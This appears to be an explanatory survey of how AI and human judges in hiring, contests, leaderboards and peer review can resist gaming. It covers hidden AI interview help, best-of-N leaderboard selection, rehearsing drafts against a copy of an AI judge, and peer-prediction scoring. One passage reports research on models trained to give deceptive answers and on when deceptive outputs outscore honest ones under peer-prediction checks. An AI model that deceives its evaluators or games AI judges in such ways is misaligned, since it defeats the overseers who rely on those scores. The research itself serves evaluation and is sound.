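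In the AI group, 9.73 percent of applicants received offers, compared with 8.70 percent in the human group. Applicants in the AI group were also 17 percent more likely to start the job and stay for at least a month. Among people who accepted offers, those in the AI group were 6 percent more likely to still be there after a month, and the paper's 2026 version reports no fall in the productivity of those hired. They should have done worse if the AI had only made weak applicants look better.

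Jabarian and Henkel attribute the improvement to more consistent questioning. The AI interviews covered more topics on average and drew out more of the kinds of answers that predicted offers in human interviews. The recruiters, who had expected the AI to do worse, gave higher interview scores to the people it had interviewed, but they relied less on those scores and more on the language test. Technical problems affected 7 percent of AI interviews, and 5 percent of applicants ended theirs because they didn't want to talk to an AI.

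This is good evidence that an AI can gather information for a human judge in entry-level hiring. It provides little evidence about gaming, because the researchers didn't measure secret help. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company.

A third group could choose their interviewer, and 78 percent picked the AI. Applicants who picked the AI had lower test scores on average, so the choice is informative. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from these data. If the employer ignores the choice, applicants gain and the employer loses. If the employer takes the choice into account, weaker applicants end up worse off than under random assignment, even when they know how the employer will interpret their choice. An employer that offers the choice as a courtesy should therefore not tell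 whoever makes the hiring decision which interviewer the applicant chose.

### Hidden help during the interview

An interview verifies a skill only if the applicant answers without help. Software can now listen to the questions and display answers on the applicant's screen. SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, warns that these answers stay hidden when an applicant shares their screen, so watching someone work through a task online isn't a reliable check either.

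Estimates of how common this is vary widely. In a survey by the professional networking app Blind, reported in Canadian HR Reporter's *Are your job candidates using AI in video interviews?*, 20 percent of 3,617 American professionals said they had secretly used AI in a job interview. Fabric's *AI in Recruitment* covers 19,368 AI-led interviews on the company's own platform between July 2025 and January 2026. Fabric flagged 38.5 percent of candidates for cheating, including 48 percent in technical roles and 12 percent in sales. Of those it flagged, 61 percent scored above the pass mark.

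Fabric has a commercial interest in these figures, and an unknown number of the flagged candidates may be innocent. But even the survey's lower figure is a problem for employers that treat a remote interview as proof. The rates are highest in technical jobs, where Aka and colleagues found interviews so useful.

Some employers, including Google, Cisco and McKinsey, have returned to interviewing applicants in person, according to the OECD's *AI-Driven Cheating and Impersonation Prompt Return to In-Person Job Interviews* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents. Interviewing everyone in person would give up the savings from AI interviews, but the arithmetic of audits suggests that employers don't need to. They can interview widely online, then repeat a few of the questions in person with the people they are about to hire. Applicants who had help online then gain nothing from it unless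 they can also answer in person.

A take-home work sample shows what an applicant can produce with whatever tools and help they have. If the job allows AI, the employer can let all applicants use the same model, then ask them to explain and change their results on the spot. If the job requires unaided work, the employer should supervise the test.

### Rewarding what the judge can check

Audits and interviews mostly punish false claims, but a judge can also reward applicants for making claims that it can check. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, tested this idea on search engines that answer questions with AI and cite web pages as sources. Owners rewrite their pages to win citations. In the paper's simulations, repeated rewriting gradually filled the pages with invented details.

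The proposed scheme compares each page with its earlier version and gives credit, up to a limit, for every fact that the earlier version supports and the rewrite makes easier to find. On a page about earphones, an eight-hour battery life, sweat resistance and the weight of each earbud all earn credit, but "industry-leading" does not. The engine subtracts this credit from the page's score for suspicious rewriting and moves the pages with the lowest totals towards the top.

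In the test on shopping questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, removing suspicious pages cut the visibility of rewritten pages by 50 percent, but it left their owners with 51 percent less exposure than they had before any rewriting. The reward scheme cut the visibility of rewritten pages by 14 percent and left owners with about as much exposure as they started with. It also produced pages that a language model rated slightly higher for quality, at an average of 0.76 out of 1 compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the other defences.

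In one variation, the researchers removed the penalty for suspicious rewriting, and page owners collected the rewards and kept manipulating. In another, they gave the model the results of the checks as text in its prompt, without reordering the pages, and the benefit disappeared. An employer that verifies claims should probably build the results into the score instead of relying on the model to take them into account.

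The scheme kept most of its advantage over a simple warning when page owners knew the rule and tried to exploit it, because the easiest way to earn credit was to add real facts. It was much worse at catching false claims when it accepted outside evidence that page owners could create, because they set up pages to support those claims.

These were simulations with small models, and the scheme checks only whether a new version agrees with an old one, so a false claim on the original page would still count as "verified". An employer would need to check claims against a better source, such as a university's records or a former employer's confirmation. A portfolio site that the applicant built wouldn't count, however many claims it supports.

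## Secret rules, random rules and repeated attempts

Keeping the rule secret or making the outcome partly random looks cheaper than checking claims. How well either works depends on how often applicants can try, because they can learn something about the rule from each attempt.

### Hiding the rule

Keeping a pass mark secret can increase a judge's errors, even though publishing it lets applicants see exactly how far to inflate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows how this happens. In its model, a judge designs its rule as if applicants will know it, then keeps it secret. Applicants guess the rule from past decisions and adjust to their guess. The "price of opacity" is how much higher the judge's error rate is when applicants respond to their guess instead of the real rule.

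In the earlier example, the employer wants everyone with a quality of 60 or more, applicants can profitably add up to 20 points, and a published mark of 80 sorts all 100 applicants correctly. Suppose the employer hides the mark and applicants think it is 75. Those between 55 and 75 inflate to 75, and those between 75 and 80 see no need to. They all fail, so the employer loses the 20 qualified applicants between 60 and 80. If applicants guess 85 instead, those between 60 and 65 think the mark is out of reach and don't try, so the employer loses five.

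Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy can change a person's outcome only from acceptance to rejection, so it helps only if the published rule would accept many people it shouldn't. If the employer had left its mark at 60, publishing it would let in 20 unqualified applicants, while hiding it from people who guess 55 would keep them all out. Secrecy therefore tends to hurt a judge that has allowed for gaming, though it can help one that hasn't.

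The researchers also simulated a secret rule using 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper. Secrecy lowered the judge's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few past decisions, and by about 4 points even when they had seen 4,096 decisions. The researchers treated the site's risk ratings as the truth and assumed how applicants would respond, so these figures are only a rough guide.

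Secrecy also favours people with connections. In one simulated case, an applicant would have got her loan by applying honestly, but the site had refused nearly everyone she could learn from. She therefore changed her application, and was refused because of the change. In hiring, a career coach who has seen hundreds of decisions can guess the rule far better than someone applying alone.

### Telling applicants part of the rule

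*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies judges that disclose part of their rule, rather than publishing all of it or none. Applicants start with beliefs about which rule the judge is using. The judge has already fixed its rule and can narrow those beliefs, but only with true statements, such as "the mark is either 90 or 100".

In one of their examples, rescaled to 100 points, applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with at least 95 are qualified. Inflating a score costs a fiftieth of the job's value per point, and the pass mark is 100. If the employer publishes the pass mark, everyone above 50 inflates their score to 100. Of every 100 applicants, 45 unqualified ones then get in along with the five qualified ones.

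Now suppose applicants think there is a 90 percent chance that the mark is 90 and a 10 percent chance that it is 100. Going from 90 to 100 costs 20 percent of the job's value and seems to add only 10 percentage points to the chance of getting it. An applicant at 80 therefore stops at 90 and fails. An applicant at 97 needs only three more points, which cost 6 percent, and so goes on to 100. Only applicants above 95 find it worthwhile to reach 100, so the employer hires exactly the right five.

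The employer never lies to applicants in this example, but it benefits from their false belief. The 45 applicants between 45 and 90 spend an average of 45 percent of the job's value to reach a mark the employer knows is wrong. The trick is also unlikely to last, since applicants will notice that nobody gets in with a 90.

Cohen and colleagues prove that when applicants differ along a single scale and the pass mark is at or above the true standard, publishing the rule in full wrongly rejects the fewest qualified people. Keeping the rule secret wrongly accepts no more unqualified people than publishing it in full. A platform that mainly wants to avoid rejecting justified appeals should therefore publish its rule, while a funder that mainly wants to avoid fraud has some reason to keep its rule secret.

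Applicants also have a claim to know how they are judged, regardless of how secrecy affects accuracy. Someone rejected under a secret rule can't tell whether the judge made a mistake, or what to do better next time. Outsiders also can't tell whether the employer changed the rule after reading the applications. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses similar risks when organisations rank language models but hide some or all of their method.

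A reasonable compromise is to publish whatever a qualified applicant needs in order to show that they are qualified. That includes the criteria, the evidence that counts and the pass mark, if the employer has raised it to allow for inflation, but not the exact test questions. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a technology company that tells candidates its interview will cover lists and binary trees, two ways of organising data, so they can study the subject but can't memorise the answers.

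It is harder to decide whether to publish an AI judge's full instructions. *What is good writing?*, by jonasmoman, quotes instructions for one contest judge that reserve scores of 8 or more for essays that "genuinely surprised you". jonasmoman thinks this line probably makes the judge overvalue novelty. Publishing such a line lets critics object to it, but it also lets entrants add surprises to raise their scores.

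### When a noisy score helps

With a fixed pass mark, one extra point can turn a rejection into a job offer. If the score is partly random, the same point raises the chance of acceptance only slightly, so earning it may not be worth the effort.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a small example. Half the applicants are qualified and score 2, and the other half are unqualified and score 1. An unqualified applicant can raise their score to 2, but the effort offsets half the value of being accepted. If the judge accepts every 2, everybody submits a 2, and only half the decisions are right. If the judge also accepts half of the 1s at random, raising a score to 2 increases the chance of acceptance from 50 to 100 percent. That gain only offsets the effort, so nobody raises their score, and 75 percent of the decisions are right.

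Like Perez-Richet and Skreta's test, this rule gives the judge a reason to break its promise, here by rejecting all the 1s. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule more accurate than the best fixed one has the same problem.

Noise in the evidence avoids the problem. Suppose the test itself gives unqualified applicants a 2 half the time. If the judge accepts every 2 and rejects every 1, 75 percent of its decisions are again right. The judge has no reason to break this rule, because it can't tell which 2s belong to unqualified applicants. An employer could create such noise by limiting what the judge sees, for example by showing it the answer to only one randomly chosen question.

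The amount of noise needed to deter inflating depends on how much inflating costs. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, an extra point raises the chance of passing by at most about 0.4/σ. If inflating by one point costs a twentieth of the job's value, a σ of 8 removes any reason to inflate.

This can help when applicants have unequal writing tools. In the earlier example, 100 applicants could add 20 points and 100 could add only 5, and every pass mark without noise produced at least 15 mistakes. With a mark of 60 and a σ of 8, nobody inflates and the employer makes about 13 mistakes. Equally good applicants also have equal chances, whichever tools they have. Braverman and Garg prove that noise can improve both accuracy and fairness, though only for some combinations of costs.

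When nobody would have manipulated their score, noise just adds error. If all 100 applicants in one group are honest, an employer using a pass mark of 60 makes no mistakes without noise and about six with it. Noise also does harm if everyone can inflate their scores equally and the employer could have avoided all mistakes by raising the pass mark to 80.

Noise also helps little when manipulation is very cheap. If a point costs only 1/160 of the job's value, σ has to be about 64. The employer then makes about 35 mistakes per 100 applicants, hardly fewer than the 40 it would make by rejecting everyone.

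Under their assumptions about the effort manipulation takes, Braverman and Garg find that some rule that gives nobody a reason to manipulate is always among the best. Perez-Richet and Skreta's best test, by contrast, requires qualified applicants to inflate their evidence. The conclusions differ because Perez-Richet and Skreta maximise the employer's gain, while Braverman and Garg maximise the judge's accuracy minus the effort of qualified applicants.

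Random outcomes are hard to defend to the people they hurt. With a σ of 8, an applicant with a quality of 62 fails four times in ten. Braverman and Garg note that the law may require identical applicants to get identical outcomes, although some research funders already use lotteries openly. Noise protects the judge only if applicants can't keep retrying. An applicant with a quality of 50 has an 11 percent chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 43 percent chance of passing at least once in five.

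### Rehearsing against a copy of the judge

An applicant with a copy of an AI judge can make those attempts privately. Suppose the judge's score for a text is its quality plus a quirk, an error that depends on the exact wording. The quirk averages zero across texts and has a standard deviation of s. The applicant writes several equally good drafts, scores them all on the copy and submits the one with the highest score.

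The best of 10 drafts has an average quirk of about 1.5s, and the best of 100 about 2.5s. If s is 4 points, an applicant gains about 6 points from writing 10 drafts and about 10 points from writing 100. The first few drafts add the most, so persuading applicants to write 10 instead of 100 would remove only about 40 percent of the gain. Applicants gain less if their drafts are minor rewordings of a single draft, because the quirks are similar.

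Now suppose the employer uses a different judge, whose quirks have the same spread as the copy's and a correlation of r with them. If quirks follow bell curves, a draft that the copy overrates by 10 points gets, on average, 10r extra points from the real judge. The expected gain therefore shrinks to r times what it was.

| Drafts | Exact copy (r = 1) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
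| 10 | 1.5s | 0.8s | 0.3s |
| 100 | 2.5s | 1.3s | 0.5s |
| 1,000 | 3.2s | 1.6s | 0.6s |

A private judge is therefore safe only to the extent that its preferences are unusual. If a company makes its judge by adding private instructions to a public model, r may still be close to 1. The company can estimate r by having both judges score many texts of known and equal quality and checking how closely the scores agree. Keeping the judge's identity private also does less harm than keeping the standard private, since good applicants don't need to know a model's quirks to show what they can do.

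Rehearsal does little damage if every applicant does the same amount, but it does harm when some rehearse and others don't. When every applicant submits the best of 10 drafts, they gain 1.5s on average, and the employer can raise its mark to match. Their quirks also vary less, with a standard deviation of about 0.6s, so the ranking becomes more accurate.

### Panels and rotation

Averaging the scores of several judges partly cancels out their quirks. The table shows how much an applicant can raise the average score of a five-judge panel by submitting the best of 10 drafts. One column is for an applicant who has copies of all five judges, and the other is for an applicant who has a copy of only one.

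| Judges' quirks | Copies of all five | Copy of one |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.7s | 0.3s |
| Correlated at 0.5 | 1.2s | 0.9s |

If its members' quirks are unrelated, the panel cuts the gain by more than half, even when the applicant can rehearse against every member. If the quirks are correlated, it helps much less, and five runs of one model barely count as a panel. Mainstream models share some tastes. In the tests by Xu, Li and Jiang, for instance, the larger models all preferred AI-written summaries to human ones. But the models also differ enough that Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, could run a contest in 2025 for essays that divide AI judges. An employer could send submissions that divide the panel to a human reader.

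A panel's voting rule also affects its accuracy. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, had 14 models check AI-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. Rejecting any feedback that at least four models judged invalid cut the largest error to 2.8 percent. Correcting the models' verdicts with a small set of human labels, which took about 200 hours to produce, cut it to 1.2 percent. This suggests that adding some human labels helps more than refining the voting rule, though the study didn't test gaming.

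Rotation, in which the employer draws one of five judges at random for each submission, uses a fifth as much computing as the panel. It gives a rehearsing applicant the same expected gain as the panel's average score. But each decision depends on a single model's quirks, so it is less accurate, and two identical applicants may get different results. Separately, changing the judge between rounds reduces the advantage of texts tuned to last year's judge, by an amount that again depends on r.

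### The ladder

In some contests, entrants don't need a copy because the organiser tells them their score after every attempt. In Kaggle's machine learning competitions, for example, entrants submit predictions, and a public leaderboard shows how well they match part of a hidden set of answers. Kaggle uses the rest of the answers for the final ranking, so that luck on the public part doesn't decide who wins.

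*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) tested how far this feedback can mislead by simulating an entrant that knew nothing about the answers and learned only from its scores. On an ordinary leaderboard, the entrant's public score rose well above chance, but it did no better than chance on fresh answers.

One solution, the ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. With a margin of 1 point and a previous best of 70, an attempt that scores 70.6 still shows 70, so the entrant can't tell it from an attempt that scored 40. An attempt that scores 71.4 shows 71 after rounding. Entrants therefore can't build on small, lucky fluctuations.

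An ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of the number of attempts, so going from 100 attempts to 10,000 could multiply it by 10. The same increase raises the ladder's guaranteed limit on the error by only about a quarter. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest using the ladder, the final top ten stayed the same except that sixth and eighth place swapped. Because the original leaderboard had been fairly accurate, the replay shows that the ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The evidence that it stops dishonest contestants comes from the simulation.

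Entrants can make a leaderboard less accurate by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. If an entrant has ten accounts, the organiser needs about ten times as many hidden answers.

The guarantee relies on averaging over many hidden answers, so it doesn't carry over directly to an AI judge that reads one essay. The principle of giving little feedback still applies. For example, a hiring site that lets people revise and resubmit could tell them only when a new version is clearly better. People could still rehearse on a private copy of the judge.

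### Choosing which score to publish

AI companies have faced the same temptation as applicants. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let companies test several unreleased versions in private and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

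To test the effect of this, the researchers, several of whom work for the competing developer Cohere, entered the same model twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two results. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the scores' margins of error overlapped. That is true, but a company that picks the best of many scores benefits from this noise.

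The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. The margins of error in the experiment were about ±20 points. If these are 95 percent intervals, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes. These figures are compatible, since more votes mean less noise. A simulation by Singh and colleagues produced larger gains, but Arena objects that those gains depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ.

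Arena also argues that testing many versions helps companies find their best model, which benefits users. The organiser can keep that benefit by choosing the winner on one set of votes and scoring it on another. Singh and colleagues instead want Arena to publish every score and allow perhaps three private versions at a time. The best of three gains about 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27. However, a company could still test more versions one after another.

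Arena's remedy, described in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets companies test several unreleased versions of a model and withdraw them. But if a model gathered votes before its release, its score stays preliminary until it has received enough fresh votes. Once testing of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the result.

Fresh votes remove the advantage of a lucky score, but if a company picks the version that suits the tastes of Arena's users, new votes from similar users will favour it too. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of Arena data and found that this data raised their win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena points out that an AI judges that test, not the site's users, so the size of the gain on Arena itself is uncertain.

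### Contests judged by AI

A single AI judge can decide a contest by a margin smaller than the random variation in its scores. At the hackathon Nebula Fog (2026), one AI judge scored 15 demonstrations, and the top three received 9.1, 8.8 and 8.5 out of 10. If running the judge again typically moved each score by 0.3 points, a second run would put the runner-up ahead about a quarter of the time, even if the winner really was 0.3 points better. Organisers can run the judge several times on the finalists and declare a tie if the order keeps changing.

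An organiser needs past entries with human scores to check whether the judge has good taste, because repeated runs don't show this. In *I've Solved Content Discovery! Conditions May Apply*, the blogger philosophybear proposed testing this by having AI score the essays from the writer Scott Alexander's review contest and comparing the results with the actual scores.

A contest can also let entrants practise without letting practice decide the main prize. AI Tinkerers' *TextArena Agent Hackathon* gave AI agents one prize of $1,000 in credits for performance on a set of games announced at the start, and three prizes worth $3,500 in total for performance on a hidden set revealed 30 minutes before the end. An essay contest could similarly give entrants a practice judge and have a different panel choose the winner. If the panel's quirks had the same spread as the practice judge's and a correlation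 of 0.2 with them, an entrant who tried 100 drafts on the practice judge would keep an advantage of about half a standard deviation, compared with two and a half if the practice judge chose the winner.

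## Scoring submissions against one another

A judge that can't check claims may still have several people's accounts of the same thing, such as two reviews of a grant proposal or two former colleagues' descriptions of an applicant. If the two people's knowledge overlaps, the judge can use each account to test the other.

### Predicting someone else's report

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed rewarding people for reports that help predict other people's reports. They called the method peer prediction, and it needs no answer key. In its logarithmic form, someone who reports a while another person reports b gets a score of

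log P(b given a) − log P(b)

P(b) is how likely report b is before the judge sees report a, and P(b given a) is how likely it is afterward. The score is positive if seeing a makes b more likely.

Suppose two reviewers read the same grant proposal. Each finds half of all proposals strong, and they agree 80 percent of the time. A reviewer whose verdict matches the other's gets ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, and one whose verdict doesn't match gets ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. If the other reviewer is honest, an honest reviewer averages 0.19, while one who says the opposite of what they think averages −0.64.

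Reviewers score best on average by being honest, because the judge treats each verdict as a forecast of the other reviewer's verdict. Saying "strong" counts as forecasting an 80 percent chance that the other reviewer will also say "strong". The logarithmic score is highest on average when a forecast matches what the reviewer believes, and a reviewer who liked the proposal does believe the chance is 80 percent. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. This is weaker than strategyproofness, which requires that nobody gain by lying whatever the others do.

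Reviewers also have to lose more from a lower score than they could gain by lying. Suppose a friend's proposal is weak, and calling it strong would be worth $100 to the reviewer. The lie lowers their average score by 0.83, so each point has to be worth more than $120 to keep them honest. An applicant reporting on their own merit has a job at stake, and few employers could offer enough to offset that.

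*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) adds the condition that a report may influence the decision but not the answer key used to score that report. If an AI judge reads both reviews and then decides which verdict was right, a persuasive reviewer can sway the judge. Higher payments don't fix this, because they reward persuasion as much as honesty. The judge should derive each reviewer's answer key from other people's reports or outside evidence.

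### Agreeing on nonsense

Honest reporting is only one of the possible equilibria. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that uninformative equilibria can give reviewers scores at least as high. The table gives each reviewer's average score when both follow the same strategy. In the middle column, the judge keeps using the original 50 and 80 percent figures. In the last column, it recalculates them from the reports it receives.

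| What both reviewers do | Original figures | Recalculated figures |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always say "strong" | 0.47 | 0 |
| Say "strong" if the title contains a colon, as half of titles do | 0.47 | 0.69 |

Recalculating removes the reward for always saying "strong", because a verdict that never changes predicts nothing. But it increases the reward for judging proposals by the colon, because the reviewers now agree perfectly. A judge could refuse credit for agreement it could predict from the proposal's title and abstract, but reviewers might then find another shared cue.

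Recalculating also takes data. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) points out that few methods give good incentives without assumptions about how people's information is related. Shannon mutual information, the average of the logarithmic score, has no unbiased estimator from a finite sample.

### Versions built on language models

A judge can apply the formula to free text by using a language model, which can assign a probability to any passage. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) had several models answer the same question. A separate and often much smaller model, the "expert", then estimated how likely one model's answer was, with and without seeing another's. An answer scored well if it helped the expert predict the others.

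In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The retraining restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the model used to compute the scores was about a sixtieth of its size. When small models judged answers directly instead, they did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

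The method was less dependable on single questions. When two copies of a model answered, one honestly and one deceptively, the honest answer scored higher on 44 to 81 percent of questions, depending on the model. Scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), which most applications probably resemble more closely.

With four participants and an expert of 7 billion parameters, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones once half the participants were deceptive, though honest answers still mostly scored better with a much smaller expert. Deception by so many participants is a concern in hiring, where more than half of applicants may well embellish their claims.

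Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, asked the judge a simpler question, whether two responses seemed to come from the same source. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses, which were translations, summaries and reviews of research papers, under about 30 instructions. Some instructions asked for faithful work, while others asked for distortion or minimal effort. The same model served as the judge and, for comparison, also judged which of two responses was better.

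The same-source score is the share of matching pairs the judge identifies correctly, plus the share of mismatched pairs it identifies correctly, minus 1. A judge that correctly identifies 80 percent of matching pairs and 90 percent of mismatched pairs scores 0.7. The score can't exceed 1, whereas Shannon mutual information has no fixed upper limit. Robertson and Koyejo prove that the number of samples needed to certify Shannon information grows exponentially with the amount being certified, while bounded measures need far fewer.

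In theory, such measures resist gaming because altering an honest report can't make it share more information with another report. The researchers tested this using AUC, here the probability that two faithful responses score higher together than a faithful one paired with a bad one (0.5 is chance level). Across nine translation and summary tasks, the same-source question had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77, while the quality question had 0.54 to 0.68, even when the judge could see the source. On reviews of research papers, the closest task to adjudication, the figures were only 0.54 and 0.49, respectively.

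The researchers then tampered with summaries of Reddit posts, for example by switching upper and lower case or adding padding. The same-source AUC fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76. The quality AUC went from 0.54 to between 0.51 and 0.54, but it had little room to fall because it was already close to chance (0.5). All four kinds of tampering also slightly raised the same-source scores, so someone could inflate the estimate even if they couldn't increase the information itself.

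A submission can also share information with the others and still contain false claims. On the same-source measure, faithful news summaries scored 0.70 and careless ones 0.39, but versions with an added conspiracy theory scored 0.62, almost the same as human-written references. An applicant who surrounds one false claim with real details might lose very few points.

Neither experiment closely resembles a contest between applicants. Most of the deceptive models followed instructions to deceive or distort, and a few had learned during training to mislead, but none had the task of winning a place by beating the scoring rule. The models also all worked from the same question or document, while each applicant describes a different life. The methods fit reviewers and referees better. For example, an employer could use the same-source question to find a reference so generic that it shares nothing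 with a colleague's account of the same person.

### When rivals mark each other

Reviewers are often scarce, so some funders and conferences ask applicants to review each other's submissions. This gives them a reason to mark each other down. Suppose three rivals score each proposal, and the highest average wins the only grant. Ana's proposal averages 80, and Ben's would average 82 if everyone were honest. If Ana gives Ben 40 instead of 82, his average drops to 68 and she wins.

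*Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues, 2022) cites a controlled experiment in which people did behave this way, and work showing that even a small share of such reviewers can significantly lower the quality of accepted papers.

An impartial rule removes the temptation by ensuring that nobody's reviews affect their own chances. In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) study groups whose members vote for one another and want only to be chosen themselves. They prove that without randomness, no impartial rule that picks a fixed number of people can guarantee even a small fraction of the best possible vote total.

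The reason is easiest to see when the rule picks one winner. Suppose Ana and Ben vote for each other, nobody else gets a vote, and the rule picks Ana. If Ben withdraws his vote, he is the only person who has received one, so any rule that gives votes any weight must pick him, and he gains by withdrawing his vote.

Their solution splits people into groups at random, counts only votes from outside a person's own group, and picks a set number of winners from each group. Ana's votes then affect only who wins in other groups. With two groups, the winners receive on average at least a quarter of the best possible vote total. The worst case is a single winner and a single vote, where the vote crosses between groups half the time and, when it does, the winner comes from the right group half the time. As the number of winners grows, the rule can use more groups and ignore fewer votes, so the loss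 shrinks towards zero.

Typical losses are smaller. Suppose reviewers judge perfectly and the only source of error is that each of two groups gets half the places. With 10 places, about 1.2 of the 10 best applicants miss out on average, because more than five of them landed in the same group. With 100 places, about 4 of the 100 best miss out.

Splitting can also separate a proposal from the people who understand it best. Dhull and colleagues measure how well reviewers' expertise matches what they review. A random split in half keeps at least half of the best possible match on average, and barely more than half in the worst case. A carefully chosen split guarantees two thirds if each person reviews one proposal, but no split can guarantee more than four sevenths if each reviews three. On data from a machine learning conference, their methods kept expertise high.

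Impartial rules don't stop people from trading favours across groups. Alon and colleagues prove that if even pairs of people can collude, no collusion-proof rule can guarantee much more than a lottery would. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) documents conference reviewers openly recruiting strangers online so that each can bid to review the other's paper.

### Evidence from telescopes

Distributed peer review, in which every applicant supplies a reviewer, has had its largest test at ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile. Since 2021, each team that wants telescope time has had to name a member to rank ten other proposals. If that person doesn't finish, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compares 8,086 proposals ranked this way with earlier ones judged by expert panels.

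Applicants disagreed with each other about as much as panel members did before discussion. Their ranks for the same proposal typically varied by 2.63 places out of ten, compared with 2.59 in a simulation based on panel members' first scores and 2.40 after discussion. About a quarter of proposals got both the best and the worst possible rank. Two applicants who ranked the same pair of proposals put them in the same order about 56 or 57 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random ranking.

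Averaging ten reviewers makes up for much of this. If opinions follow bell curves, that level of agreement means a correlation of about 0.2 between two reviewers, but about 0.7 between the averages of two separate groups of ten.

The study was not a controlled trial, because ALMA began hiding applicants' names from all reviewers at the same time. It also didn't look for sabotage, though widespread sabotage should have increased disagreement. Applicants had little to gain from sabotage, because ALMA receives about 1,600 proposals a year and a reviewer who ranks ten of them can lower one only by raising another.

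Smaller trials gave similar results. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) describes one at the European Southern Observatory with 172 volunteers. Agreement about which proposals belonged in the top quarter was about 40 percent, the same as for panels. At the Gemini Observatory, volunteers ranked nine proposals. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports that the regular committee ranked the volunteers' top two third and fourth, and that both groups put the same three at the bottom.

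The US National Science Foundation (NSF) went further in a 2013 pilot: applicants who agreed with the overall ranking could move their own proposals up by as much as two places. This encourages reviewers to take care, but also to guess what others will think. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) warns that controversial, high-risk proposals tend to get mixed reviews, and that a large enough group of applicants could target one subfield and promote each other's proposals. The plan behind the pilot, *Telescope Time Without Tears* (2009), suggests telling all applicants to support exciting speculative work, so that they will rank it highly to match everyone else.

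Peer prediction gives reviewers more reason to report unusual opinions than a simple bonus for agreement does. Suppose each of two reviewers finds one proposal in ten brilliant, and when one does, the other agrees 40 percent of the time. With a bonus for matching, a reviewer who finds a proposal brilliant should call it ordinary, because that matches 60 percent of the time. Under the logarithmic score, saying "brilliant" averages 0.31 and saying "ordinary" averages −0.14, because agreement on a rare verdict scores higher. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) extends peer prediction to rankings, which these reviewers produce.

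### Authors who rank their own papers

An author with several papers usually has some idea which is best. In 2021, the statistician Weijie Su proposed the isotonic mechanism, which uses that knowledge to correct reviewers' scores. The author ranks their own papers, and the conference adjusts the reviewers' scores to fit that ranking while keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible. If reviewers give two papers 6 and 7 but the author ranks the first one higher, both get 6.5.

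If the ranking is correct, this correction never increases the total squared error of the scores. Su also proved that authors do best on average by giving the true order, provided they know it and reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for every paper. The proof assumes that an author's payoff is convex, meaning that each extra point on a paper is worth at least as much as the one before.

Convexity matters because a false ranking tends to conflict with the reviewers' scores, and each conflict pulls scores together. Suppose an author has papers worth 8 and 5.5, and reviewers score them correctly. The papers keep those scores if the author ranks them honestly, but both get the average, 6.75, if the author reverses the ranking. If a paper's value to the author is the square of its score, the two papers are worth a total of 94.3 under the honest ranking and 91.1 under the reversed one.

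A pass mark breaks this assumption. If the conference accepts every paper that scores at least 6, the honest author gets one paper accepted, while the dishonest author gets both accepted. The mechanism therefore works better when rewards keep rising with the score than when papers are simply accepted or rejected.

At the 2023 machine learning conference ICML, 1,331 of the 4,505 authors with at least two papers ranked their own submissions. *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023) reports that review scores corrected using these rankings were consistently closer than the raw scores to a stand-in for the papers' true scores. But authors knew that their rankings wouldn't affect any decision. A *Rejoinder* (2026) to commentators on the experiment acknowledges that authors might rank a safe paper lower to help a borderline one get accepted.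 *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025) adds that conferences happen every year, so authors could try different ranking strategies and learn which ones work.

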